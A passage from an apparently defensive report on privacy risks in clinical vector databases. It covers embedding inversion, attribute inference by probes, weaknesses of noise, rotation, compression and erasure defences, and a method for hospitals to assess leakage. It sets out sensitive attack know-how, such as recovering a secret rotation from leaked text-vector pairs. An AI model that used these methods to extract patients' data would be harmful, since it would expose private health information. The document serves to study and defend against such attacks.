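This definition covers attributes as well as wording, but a small budget makes a cardiology note almost indistinguishable from a dermatology note, which ruins search. Researchers who work with embeddings therefore often use a weaker version, metric differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance between the two texts:

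$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

Among the invented notes, the vectors of the two heart notes are 0.25 apart when scaled to length 1, while those of the chest-pain note and the rash note are 1.23 apart. With a budget of 10, an output can be at most 12 times as likely for one heart note as for the other, but the limit for the chest-pain note and the rash note is a factor of about 215,000. The guarantee makes it hard to tell which of two similar notes produced a vector, but it places almost no limit on what the vector reveals about clinical area. The actual leakage may be smaller than the limit, and only a test with a probe can measure it.

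### SPARSE: noise aimed at a chosen concept

Adding equal noise in every direction also damages information that nobody needs to hide. In February 2026, *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* introduced SPARSE, which puts most of the noise in the parts of the vector affected by a chosen concept, such as disease names.

To find those places, the software takes sentences that contain the sensitive words and makes copies without them. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart, together with a mask that gives each number in the vector a weight from 0 to 1. Training penalises large masks, so high weights should remain only where the classifier needs them. After rescaling the weights to average 1, the software draws noise with probability density

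$$f(\eta)\propto\exp\left(-\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\eta_i^2}{m_i}}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th number, plus one millionth to avoid division by zero. A number with a weight of 1.8 receives noise three times as large as one with a weight of 0.2. If all the weights were 1, the formula would give equal noise.

SPARSE satisfies metric differential privacy, but its distances use the same weights. The researchers argue that the guarantee matches that of equal noise up to a constant, but this constant can be very large. For a number with a weight of zero, the guarantee is 1,000 times weaker, so a budget of 10 protects it no better than a budget of 10,000 would under equal noise. If such numbers also carry the clinical area, the formal guarantee gives the area almost no protection.

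The privacy budgets are hard to compare with those in other studies. At a budget of 10, the published sampling method produces noise with an average length of about 77 for a vector of 768 numbers, while GTR-base normally produces vectors of length 1. Search would fail with that much noise, but the measured loss was modest, so the experiments must have used a different scale.

In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Vec2Text on the protected vectors and counted the sensitive words in its output. On STS12, a collection of sentence pairs, Vec2Text recovered 60% of these words without protection. With a budget of 10, it recovered 22% under equal noise and 19% under SPARSE. Usefulness, measured by how well vector similarities agreed with human ratings, fell from 74 to 61 under equal noise and to 65 under SPARSE.

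SPARSE had a larger advantage on NFCorpus, where leakage fell from 88% to 30% under equal noise and to 12% under SPARSE. SPARSE also kept more of the search quality, except at a budget of 5, where equal noise kept more. However, the NFCorpus texts averaged only about three words. On STS14, another sentence collection, SPARSE leaked more than equal noise at budgets of 20 and above, so its benefit is less consistent than the researchers claim.

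The next table shows the share of sensitive words recovered from MIMIC-III sentences, which averaged 15 words, with a budget of 10.

| Sensitive words | No protection | Equal noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |

These figures measure wording, so they do not show how well an attacker could infer each attribute. The output might omit "male" and still mention a prostate. The researchers did not train probes on the protected vectors or measure how useful the protected MIMIC-III vectors were for search.

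In the SPARSE case study, text rebuilt from a protected vector can omit the targeted detail and still reveal other facts about the patient. In one example, the goal was to hide the age of a 68-year-old white man with diabetes, high blood pressure and raised blood fats. With a budget of 5, the rebuilt text gave no age but still described a white male with diabetes. In another, the goal was to hide the word "coronary" in a sentence about a man with coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. The rebuilt text was "an active male with myocardial infarction, congestive heart disease". The study counts this as a success because "coronary" is missing, although any reader would place the patient in cardiology.

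Protecting one word also reduces leakage of related words. When the researchers protected the name of a weekday, leakage of that word fell by 76%, of similar words by 46% and of unrelated words by 12%. This partial protection is unlikely to hide a clinical area, since one remaining clue may be enough to reveal it. An organisation could define the protected concept as every word that points to cardiology, but the researchers acknowledge that the method loses its advantage when the concept becomes very broad.

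### Compression

Organisations compress vectors mainly to save space, by storing each number less precisely or by keeping fewer numbers. Storing one bit for each of 768 numbers reduces a vector from 24,576 bits to 768. That is still more than enough to encode the wording of a 32-token text, let alone its clinical area. In *Ghost Vectors*, one-bit storage cut the attack's ROUGE-L margin above the floor by more than half.

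Similarity survives compression well because compression methods are designed to preserve it. One common method draws random directions and stores one bit for each, recording which side of the plane perpendicular to that direction the vector lies on. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$, each bit differs with probability $\theta/180°$. The chest-pain note and the other heart note are 14° apart, so about 20 of 256 bits would differ. The chest-pain note and the rash note are 76° apart, so about 108 would differ. An attacker who knew the clinical area of the other heart note could still assign the chest-pain note to the same area. Compression can make wording harder to recover, but it leaves the clinical area exposed as long as it preserves the nearest neighbours.

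### Secret scaling and rotation

An organisation can also transform its vectors with a secret key. Feng and colleagues point out that multiplying every vector by the same secret number does not protect them, because an attacker can rescale each vector to length 1.

A secret rotation, which multiplies every vector by a secret matrix $R$ that preserves lengths and angles, is harder to undo. Since

$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb)=a\cdot b$$

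search works exactly as before, provided the organisation also rotates each query. Rotating the invented vectors by 90 degrees turns the chest-pain note from (4, 3) into (−3, 4) and the other heart note from (12, 5) into (−5, 12). Their similarity is still 0.97. But (−5, 12) was the original vector of the rash note, so an attacker who knew the encoder and not the rotation would mistake the other heart note for a rash. A published inversion model or a comparison with label names would fail in the same way.

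The protection lasts only as long as the rotation stays secret. An attacker with leaked texts and their rotated vectors can recover the rotation matrix with the calculation ALGEN uses. For vectors of 768 numbers, 768 suitable pairs are enough to determine it exactly. Even without pairs, the alignment method in *mini-vec2vec*, which looks for a rotation between two encoders' vectors, might recover the matrix from a large enough collection.

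An attacker with labelled vectors from the same database can predict attributes without finding the rotation. A linear probe trained on rotated vectors makes the same predictions as one trained on the originals, because rotating the probe's weights cancels the rotation of the vectors. The clusters also keep their shape, so they are as easy to name as before.

### Storing questions in place of notes

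Feng and colleagues propose SHAQ, which removes the document's own vector from the database. A language model writes questions that the document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of ten of them in random order. A separate table links each question to its document, so a user's query retrieves the document by matching one of its questions.

On NFCorpus, search quality barely changed, but the ROUGE-1 score of the rebuilt text fell to 0.26, compared with 0.37 under noise. At best, inversion can now recover a question about the document. Across ten collections, an attacker who knew the whole method scored 0.34 on average.

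The study did not test whether attributes leak, but there is good reason to expect that they do, because the stored questions must cover the document's subject for the search to work. For the chest-pain note, a stored question might be "What does raised troponin mean in a patient with chest pain?" An attacker who recovered that question, or only classified its vector, would learn the clinical area without recovering the note. The method also gives the attacker ten vectors to infer the clinical area from.

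### Removing an attribute from a vector

Adversarial training and linear erasure directly target a chosen attribute. In adversarial training, a classifier learns to predict the attribute from the vector, while the model that produces the vector learns to make that classifier fail. Linear erasure finds the directions in finished vectors that a linear probe uses to predict the attribute, and removes them.

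In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested both on clinical text. They used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays from discharge notes. Such a model computes a vector for every token as it reads a note, and a hospital might store some of these vectors for monitoring or search. The researchers examined the vector of the last token before the summary begins and the average of all the token vectors. This average resembles an ordinary sentence embedding.

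The attribute was the patient's race as recorded by the hospital, in five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. About 72% of the cleaned dataset was White, so Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of notes from each group, both in the 20,000 notes used to train the probes and in the 2,500 used to test them. Chance accuracy was therefore 0.20. No patient appeared in both sets.

Their method, SurfaceLoRA, trains the model with two aims:

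$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{race}}(\theta,\phi),\qquad \min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{race}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The losses measure errors in the summary and in the race prediction. The classifier, with parameters $\phi$, predicts race from the last-token vector. Training adjusts the model's trainable parameters, $\theta$, to improve the summary and worsen the classifier's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. After training, the researchers fitted new probes to the resulting vectors.

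| Vector | Accuracy of linear probe | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, model trained only to summarise | 0.230 | 0.04 |
| Last token, treated model | 0.203 | 0.00 |
| Average of all tokens, same treated model | about 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Average of all tokens, model trained to clean the average | 0.308 | 0.14 |

A probe on the treated last-token vector scored within the margin of error of chance, and a more flexible probe did little better, at 0.206. Untreated versions scored only about 0.21 to 0.23, so the treatment removed a small leak. A much larger leak remained in the averaged vector, and even training aimed at that vector hardly reduced it. The last row comes from validation data, but the gap from chance is too large for that to matter. In a separate check on recorded gender, the averaged vector also remained highly predictive after the last-token vector revealed less.

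Removing race information from one vector does not ensure that it is absent from another, because the training penalises only race information in the vector given to the classifier. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging collects faint cues spread over many tokens, and this effect could be strong. Suppose each token's vector contains a cue of size 0.1 and random variation of size 1. A probe would hardly detect the cue in a single token. If the variation is independent across tokens, averaging 400 of them leaves the cue at 0.1 but shrinks the variation to $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The cue is then twice the size of the variation and much easier to detect.

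The result was also sensitive to training length. Training the same model for 2,000 steps instead of 1,200 raised the probe's accuracy from 0.203 to 0.227. Increasing $\lambda$ to 0.5 halved the quality of the summaries and still left accuracy at 0.228 after 2,000 steps. An organisation using this method would have to test the exact version it deployed and retest after every update.

Linear erasure produced no clear benefit. INLP removed 100 directions by repeatedly training a linear probe and removing the directions it used. Accuracy went from 0.214 to 0.212, while removing 100 random directions left it at 0.214. With 2,500 test notes, the margin of error is about 0.016, so the experiment could not distinguish between these methods. Linear erasure can also leave patterns that only a more flexible probe would find.

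Cleaning the stored vector also did not remove information about race from the summaries. A text classifier predicted race with an accuracy of 0.299 from the treated model's summaries and 0.298 from the human-written versions. A hospital that protected the vectors but shared the summaries would still reveal this information.

### When search depends on the attribute

Doctors seldom search by race, so a hospital could remove it from the vectors without defeating their purpose. Removing clinical area, however, would make the vectors much less useful for search. If there were 40 equally common areas and the vectors contained no information about them, only about one nearest neighbour in 40 would come from the same area. A doctor looking for cases like the chest-pain note would mostly get notes from other areas.

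In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate separates cardiology from dermatology and an erasure method sets it to zero. The chest-pain note becomes (0, 3), the other heart note (0, 5) and the rash note (0, 12). All three vectors now point the same way, so the similarity between any two is 1, and a similarity search can no longer separate the heart notes from the rash note. Real vectors have hundreds of other dimensions, which would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

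A hospital could instead keep a separate database for each department and remove from the vectors only the information that distinguishes departments. Doctors could still find similar cases within a department, such as cardiology. But anyone who knew which database a record was in would also know its clinical area.

Names are easier to remove, because a search for similar symptoms rarely needs the patient's name and software can delete it before the text reaches the encoder. How much this harms search depends on what users look for. When SPARSE's developers removed personal and other identifying details from a collection of financial questions, the search score fell from 33.6 to 21.2, perhaps because the questions depended on the names of companies or places.

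Age and sex are harder to separate from a note's medical content than names are, but easier than clinical area. A cardiologist may not need a patient's exact age to find similar cases, but paediatrics is defined by age, and a note about a pregnancy reveals the patient's sex. A vector therefore cannot completely hide age or sex and still support searches for the conditions linked to them.

### Access control and encryption

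Access control does not change the vector, so it prevents inversion and attribute inference only by people who cannot obtain a copy. Liu and colleagues point out that a hospital may strictly control access to its notes but let monitoring or analytics staff use the vectors under looser rules. Those staff could then infer information from the vectors that they are not permitted to read in the notes.

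Encrypting the database on disk stops someone who steals the disk from reading the vectors. But an ordinary system must decrypt the vectors to search them, so an administrator of the running system may still be able to read them.

Encrypted search lets a server find similar records without seeing the vectors or the query in readable form, so the server has nothing to invert. Some schemes still let it see the identifiers of the records each search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues found in *More Than You Expect!* (November 2026) that this can expose the records' categories. Notes on the same subject tend to come back in response to the same queries, so over many searches an observer can see which records belong together. A little outside knowledge may then be enough to name the groups.

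The researchers observed 2,000 searches of each collection and assumed that the observer already knew the category of 1% of the records. With four news topics, the observer identified the category of 84% of the remaining records that appeared in the results. With 21 subjects of medical exam questions, the observer identified 47%, while always naming the largest subject would have identified 10%. Tests on a working encrypted search system gave almost the same accuracy. An observer who knew only how common each category was did much worse, identifying 67% for the news topics and 7% for the medical subjects, which is less than always naming the largest subject.

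The attack depends on recognising the same record across searches, which replacing real identifiers with fixed codes does not prevent. Changing the codes regularly might help. The attack's accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues simulated this, but they assumed that nothing else would link the old codes to the new ones. The attack does not work against encrypted search schemes that also hide which records a search returns, but these schemes need more computation and communication.

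## Judging the privacy risk of a stored vector database

An organisation that has tried and failed to invert its own embeddings may want to tell patients or regulators that its vector database is safe. To get from the failed attempt to that conclusion, it has to assume four things:

1. The inversion attack it tested is as good as any that an attacker would use.
2. The reconstruction score reflects all the information in the vectors.
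3. Only the wording of the texts matters.
4. All of this will stay true for as long as anyone holds the vectors.

### Where the argument for safety breaks down

Testing with a weak attack can make vulnerable vectors look safe. On the same GTR-base vectors, two older methods recovered no test passage exactly, while Vec2Text recovered 92%. Strong attacks do not need especially large amounts of computing power. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text models for three encoders on five professional graphics cards, taking between 32 and 62 hours per encoder. An attacker who lacks the skill could hire someone. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB tells organisations to account for that possibility and cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

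Reconstruction scores don't measure much of what a vector reveals. In *Ghost Vectors*, the text rebuilt from synthetic clinical records scored barely above the baseline for unrelated text, yet it contained half of the patients' surnames. An attacker can also extract information without rebuilding the text. Zhu and colleagues identified criminal charges more often by comparing stored vectors directly with label names than by rebuilding the text first.

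Even when the text cannot be recovered, a stored vector database poses a privacy risk if someone can connect a label such as "psychiatry" with a patient. In some databases, such as one whose vectors nobody can link to a person, the risk depends only on whether the wording can be recovered. An organisation that assumes this about its own database has to show that it is true.

The last premise is about time. GEIA, one of the two older methods, appeared in the same year as Vec2Text, so a failed test can go out of date within a year. The EDPB expects the likelihood of re-identification to rise as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available, and it recommends periodic reassessment. A reassessment may also be necessary after a leak of anything the protection depended on, such as the key to a secret rotation, but it cannot bring back copies that have already been stolen.

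A database may still be safe even though this argument fails. Its vectors may reveal nothing that matters, or the people who could obtain them may be unable to link them to a patient. An organisation has to test each possibility separately.

### Choosing the vectors, attributes and attackers

The test should use the vectors as the organisation stores them, after any chunking, compression or added noise. Liu and colleagues recommend this because their treatment hid race in one vector of a note but left it much easier to predict from another. Their test cut each input to 1,024 tokens, so its results would not apply to a hospital that splits long notes into chunks and embeds them all. That hospital should test the chunks and then combine the predictions for each note, as an attacker would. It should also look for vectors in backups and index files, where deleted records can remain.

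The metadata needs a separate check, which can be a count of the records with a unique combination of details. Suppose a database holds 10,000 notes, each from a different patient, with a visit date, an age and a sex. If the notes were spread evenly over 365 days, 80 ages and two sexes, about 84% of them would have a unique combination. Real ages and dates are less evenly spread, so the true figure would be lower, but a colleague who knew these three facts about a patient could still often find the right record.

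Before anyone sees a result, clinicians should help choose which attributes to test, based on which could harm a patient if revealed. A list of 40 clinical areas may be too coarse if the HIV clinic belongs to the infectious diseases department, because a probe for "infectious diseases" would not show whether the vectors separate HIV notes from pneumonia notes.

The EDPB's draft lists people who might try to identify someone, including rogue employees, partners, colleagues, neighbours and cybercriminals. These people have different information. A patient's brother may know only the date of an appointment, while an administrator at the hosting company has the database but doesn't know the patient. The draft therefore asks how likely it is that such information will be combined. A hospital might test its database against at least two attackers, an administrator who has the vectors and knows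 the encoder, and a thief who has the whole database, some labelled notes and one patient's appointment date. If the encoder is public or sold as a commercial service, the assessment should assume, as Elaasar and Lopes do, that the attacker can run it.

### Running the tests

Inversion, a probe and a label-name comparison represent attackers with different resources, so an assessment should include all three. The probe test should use both a linear and a more flexible classifier, as Liu and colleagues did. For the label-name comparison, the assessor should try several phrasings, such as "HIV", "HIV clinic follow-up" and "review of antiretroviral treatment". The best phrasing should be chosen on one set of notes and its accuracy measured on another, because its score on the first set may be due to luck.

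The training and test notes should come from different patients. A patient's notes repeat the same history and turns of phrase, so a probe trained on some of them may label the others by matching them to the patient and repeating the earlier label. However, if an earlier leak exposed labelled notes about the same patients, an attacker could exploit this matching, and the hospital should measure that risk in a separate test.

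Every result needs to be reported with a base rate. The legal reason is in the EDPB's draft, which distinguishes an inference that relies on a person's own data from one that anyone could draw from general knowledge. One way to tell them apart, according to the draft, is to repeat the inference with that person's data removed. Maria Keller's vector, for example, discloses only what an attacker could not have inferred about her without it.

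A shuffled-label control checks whether the test is sound. The assessor gives each patient a random label, keeping the original proportions, applies it to all of that patient's notes, and then trains and tests the probe as before. These labels are unrelated to the notes' contents, so the probe should do no better than guessing. If it clearly does better, the same patients have probably ended up in both the training and test sets. The assessor can also repeat the shuffle to see how much scores vary by chance. If the true labels were unrelated to the vectors, the probe would score higher with them than with all 99 shuffled versions in only about one test in a hundred.

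Results for small groups are uncertain. If the test set has ten notes from the HIV clinic and the probe finds nine, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. If those notes come from only five patients, even that interval is too narrow, so the calculation should treat the patient as the unit. Larger tests have some uncertainty too. Elaasar and Lopes give no confidence intervals, but sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way for their highest exact-match rate, 47.4% of 800 samples. A second training run might change that rate by more.

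The assessment should report results for rare groups separately. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it, and an average over 10,000 notes cannot show this for the people described in 50 of them. In its draft, the EDPB also expects organisations to document their tests and keep the records.

The table gives the strongest statement that each test can support.

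| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Someone with this attack and this knowledge can recover the measured share of the text | This attack did not recover the wording of these notes |
| Probe, on unseen patients | Someone with similar labelled notes can infer this attribute better than by guessing | These classifiers did not find the attribute with this many labelled notes |
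| Label-name comparison | Someone with the encoder can infer the attribute without labelled notes | These label names did not work, but a probe might |
| Metadata check | Someone who knows these facts about a patient can pick out the record | These facts do not pick out a record, but others might |

No entry in the right-hand column means that the database is safe. An organisation can make a stronger case by combining results from several well-designed attacks that failed, if it states which attackers and attributes it tested.

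### Fifty notes from an HIV clinic

The following invented example shows how to read a probe's results for a rare group. A hospital database holds 10,000 notes, of which 50 come from the HIV clinic. A probe has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 45 of those 50. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also flags 199 of the other 9,950. The share of flagged notes that really come from the clinic is

$$\frac{45}{45+199}\approx0.18$$

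A flagged note has an 18% chance of coming from the HIV clinic, so anyone who concluded that it did would be wrong more than four times out of five. But the chance was only 0.5% before the flag, so the flag raised it by a factor of 37. Overall accuracy does not show this increase, because always answering "not the HIV clinic" would be right more often than the probe.

A test with equal numbers from each group would give the opposite impression. Given 50 notes from the HIV clinic and 50 others, the same probe would flag 45 of the first and one of the second, so 98% of its flags would be correct. Liu and colleagues balanced their groups like this, which is a good way to test whether a vector contains an attribute. To estimate what an attacker could conclude about a real patient, the assessor has to redo the calculation with the real proportions.

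In a group this rare, the false-positive rate matters more than the sensitivity. Finding all 50 of the clinic's notes would raise the share of correct flags only to 20%, while halving the number of false positives would raise it to 31%. An attacker can often reduce false positives, while missing more of the clinic's notes, by flagging only the notes that the probe scores as most likely to come from the clinic. If a stricter setting found 25 of the clinic's notes and flagged ten others, 71% of the flags would be correct. The assessment should therefore report results at several settings.

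Metadata can have a similar effect. Suppose the visit date and the building narrow the search to 200 notes, ten of them from the HIV clinic. At the original setting, the probe would flag nine of the ten and about four of the other 190, so about 70% of the flags would be correct.

A second note about the same patient can change the risk again. Suppose the database covers 5,000 patients with two notes each. For 25 patients, both notes come from the HIV clinic, and for the others, neither does. The attacker looks for patients for whom the probe has flagged both notes. The table gives the average number of such patients under three assumptions.

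| How the two notes are related | Clinic patients flagged twice | Other patients flagged twice | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the two notes are independent | 20.3 | 2.0 | 91% |
| Half of the false flags recur on the second note | 20.3 | 49.8 | 29% |
| The second note is a copy of the first | 22.5 | 99.5 | 18% |

A probe's errors on the same patient's notes are rarely independent, so a second flag usually doesn't turn a weak suspicion into near certainty, as it would if they were. Doctors copy text from earlier notes and reuse templates, and whatever caused an error at one visit is often still there at the next. For example, a patient with hepatitis B may take tenofovir, which doctors also prescribe for HIV. A probe that has learned to associate the drug with the HIV clinic could flag that patient's notes year after year.

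Patients of the HIV clinic also visit other departments. A note about a patient's broken wrist may give no hint of the clinic, so an attacker who treated that as evidence against HIV would be misled. The assessor should group the real notes by patient and count how often the combined prediction is right, rather than multiply the probabilities for single notes.

Whether an 18% chance matters depends on how someone would use it. Under the EDPB's draft, the test is whether a technique gives an answer precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently, but the draft sets no percentage. A cautious employer might ignore an 18% chance, but a blackmailer might use the flags to choose whom to investigate. The people behind the 199 false flags could also suffer, as could a patient without HIV who visited the clinic only for a test or preventive medicine.

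### What security guidance asks for

Published guidance focuses more on controlling access to the vectors than on testing what they reveal. OWASP is a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, and embedding inversion among the dangers. The entry recommends measures including fine-grained permissions, strict partitions between groups of users, classification of the stored data, and search logs that nobody can alter. It recommends no test for inversion or attribute inference, although it cites Song and Raghunathan's paper, which covers both.

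OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its top 10 list in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. A longer OWASP catalogue of 21 data security risks, released in March 2026, has separate entries for the security of vector stores and for "Inference & Data Reconstruction". This distinction is useful because a well-guarded database can still hold vectors that reveal a great deal to authorized users.

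FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also recognises both kinds of leak. Its *Information Leaked to Vector Store* warns that embeddings can expose sensitive information through inversion or inference, especially where access management, encryption and auditing are lacking. *Embedding inversion and membership inference on the vector store*, from its threat catalogue, adds that an attacker may probe stored vectors to learn whether they include a specific piece of confidential information. Attribute inference is easier to overlook in research on retrieval-augmented generation. Mu and colleagues' review draws on 152 papers and illustrates five kinds of attack, including embedding inversion and membership inference, but has no separate category for attribute inference.

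The DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, published guidance on retrieval-augmented generation in 2025, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, which mainly covers systems that an organisation runs on its own premises. The DSK calls for a legal basis for embedding personal data, roles that limit who can search which parts of the database, and separation between departments or customers. Organisations should also remove or anonymise personal data that the system does not need before they embed the text. The DSK accepts that an organisation may process even health data in this way if it meets the legal requirements, because the data stay in a database where the organisation can control access and do not become part of the language model.

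The DSK also considers it an advantage that an organisation can find and delete individual entries. Given the results in *Ghost Vectors*, an organisation that relies on deletion should check the files on disk as well as the search results. The DSK names membership inference and data poisoning (planting false or harmful content) as examples of attacks on the stored data. It does not discuss embedding inversion or attribute inference.

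Under the EDPB's draft, a company that stores vectors on a hospital's behalf must treat them as personal data if they are personal data for the hospital, even if the company could not identify a patient itself. A hospital therefore cannot take its vectors outside data protection law by sending coded copies to a contractor that works on its instructions. If a research institute receives the data and decides independently what to do with them, identifiability would be assessed from the institute's own perspective. The draft accepts contract terms that forbid the recipient to identify anyone only as a complement to technical measures.

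### Keeping the effort in proportion

Restricting access to the vectors is sometimes a better use of an organisation's time than further testing. Suppose 30 members of staff may read a hospital's psychiatric notes but 300 can export the vectors. A probe would estimate what the other 270 could learn. Giving the vectors the same permissions as the notes would prevent them from learning it, and the hospital could do this without knowing how accurate a probe would be. It could also apply the notes' retention periods and logging to the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes, who studied inversion, conclude that their results support both access controls and explicit risk assessment.

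Testing also adds little when the database stores the text next to its vector, as in the system the DSK describes. The hospital should then focus on preventing theft. The vectors still add risk if they are easier to obtain than the text, for example because the hospital encrypts only the text. They also add risk if the software computed them before removing patients' names from the text, because an inversion attack might recover those names.

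A full assessment is most useful when an organisation wants to treat its vectors as less sensitive than the notes, for example by sharing them with researchers, keeping them after deleting the notes, or describing them as anonymous. The organisation cannot rely on access control to decide whether this is acceptable, because recipients would have permission to use the vectors.

The hospital can start with the quickest test. Comparing 10,000 vectors with 40 embedded label names takes 400,000 similarity calculations, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds. A linear probe takes little longer if the hospital already has labels, whereas training an inversion model can take days on several graphics cards. If a simple probe can pick out the HIV clinic's notes, the hospital has enough evidence to drop the plan without running the inversion test. If the probe fails, the hospital will need to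 run the more demanding tests before relying on that result.
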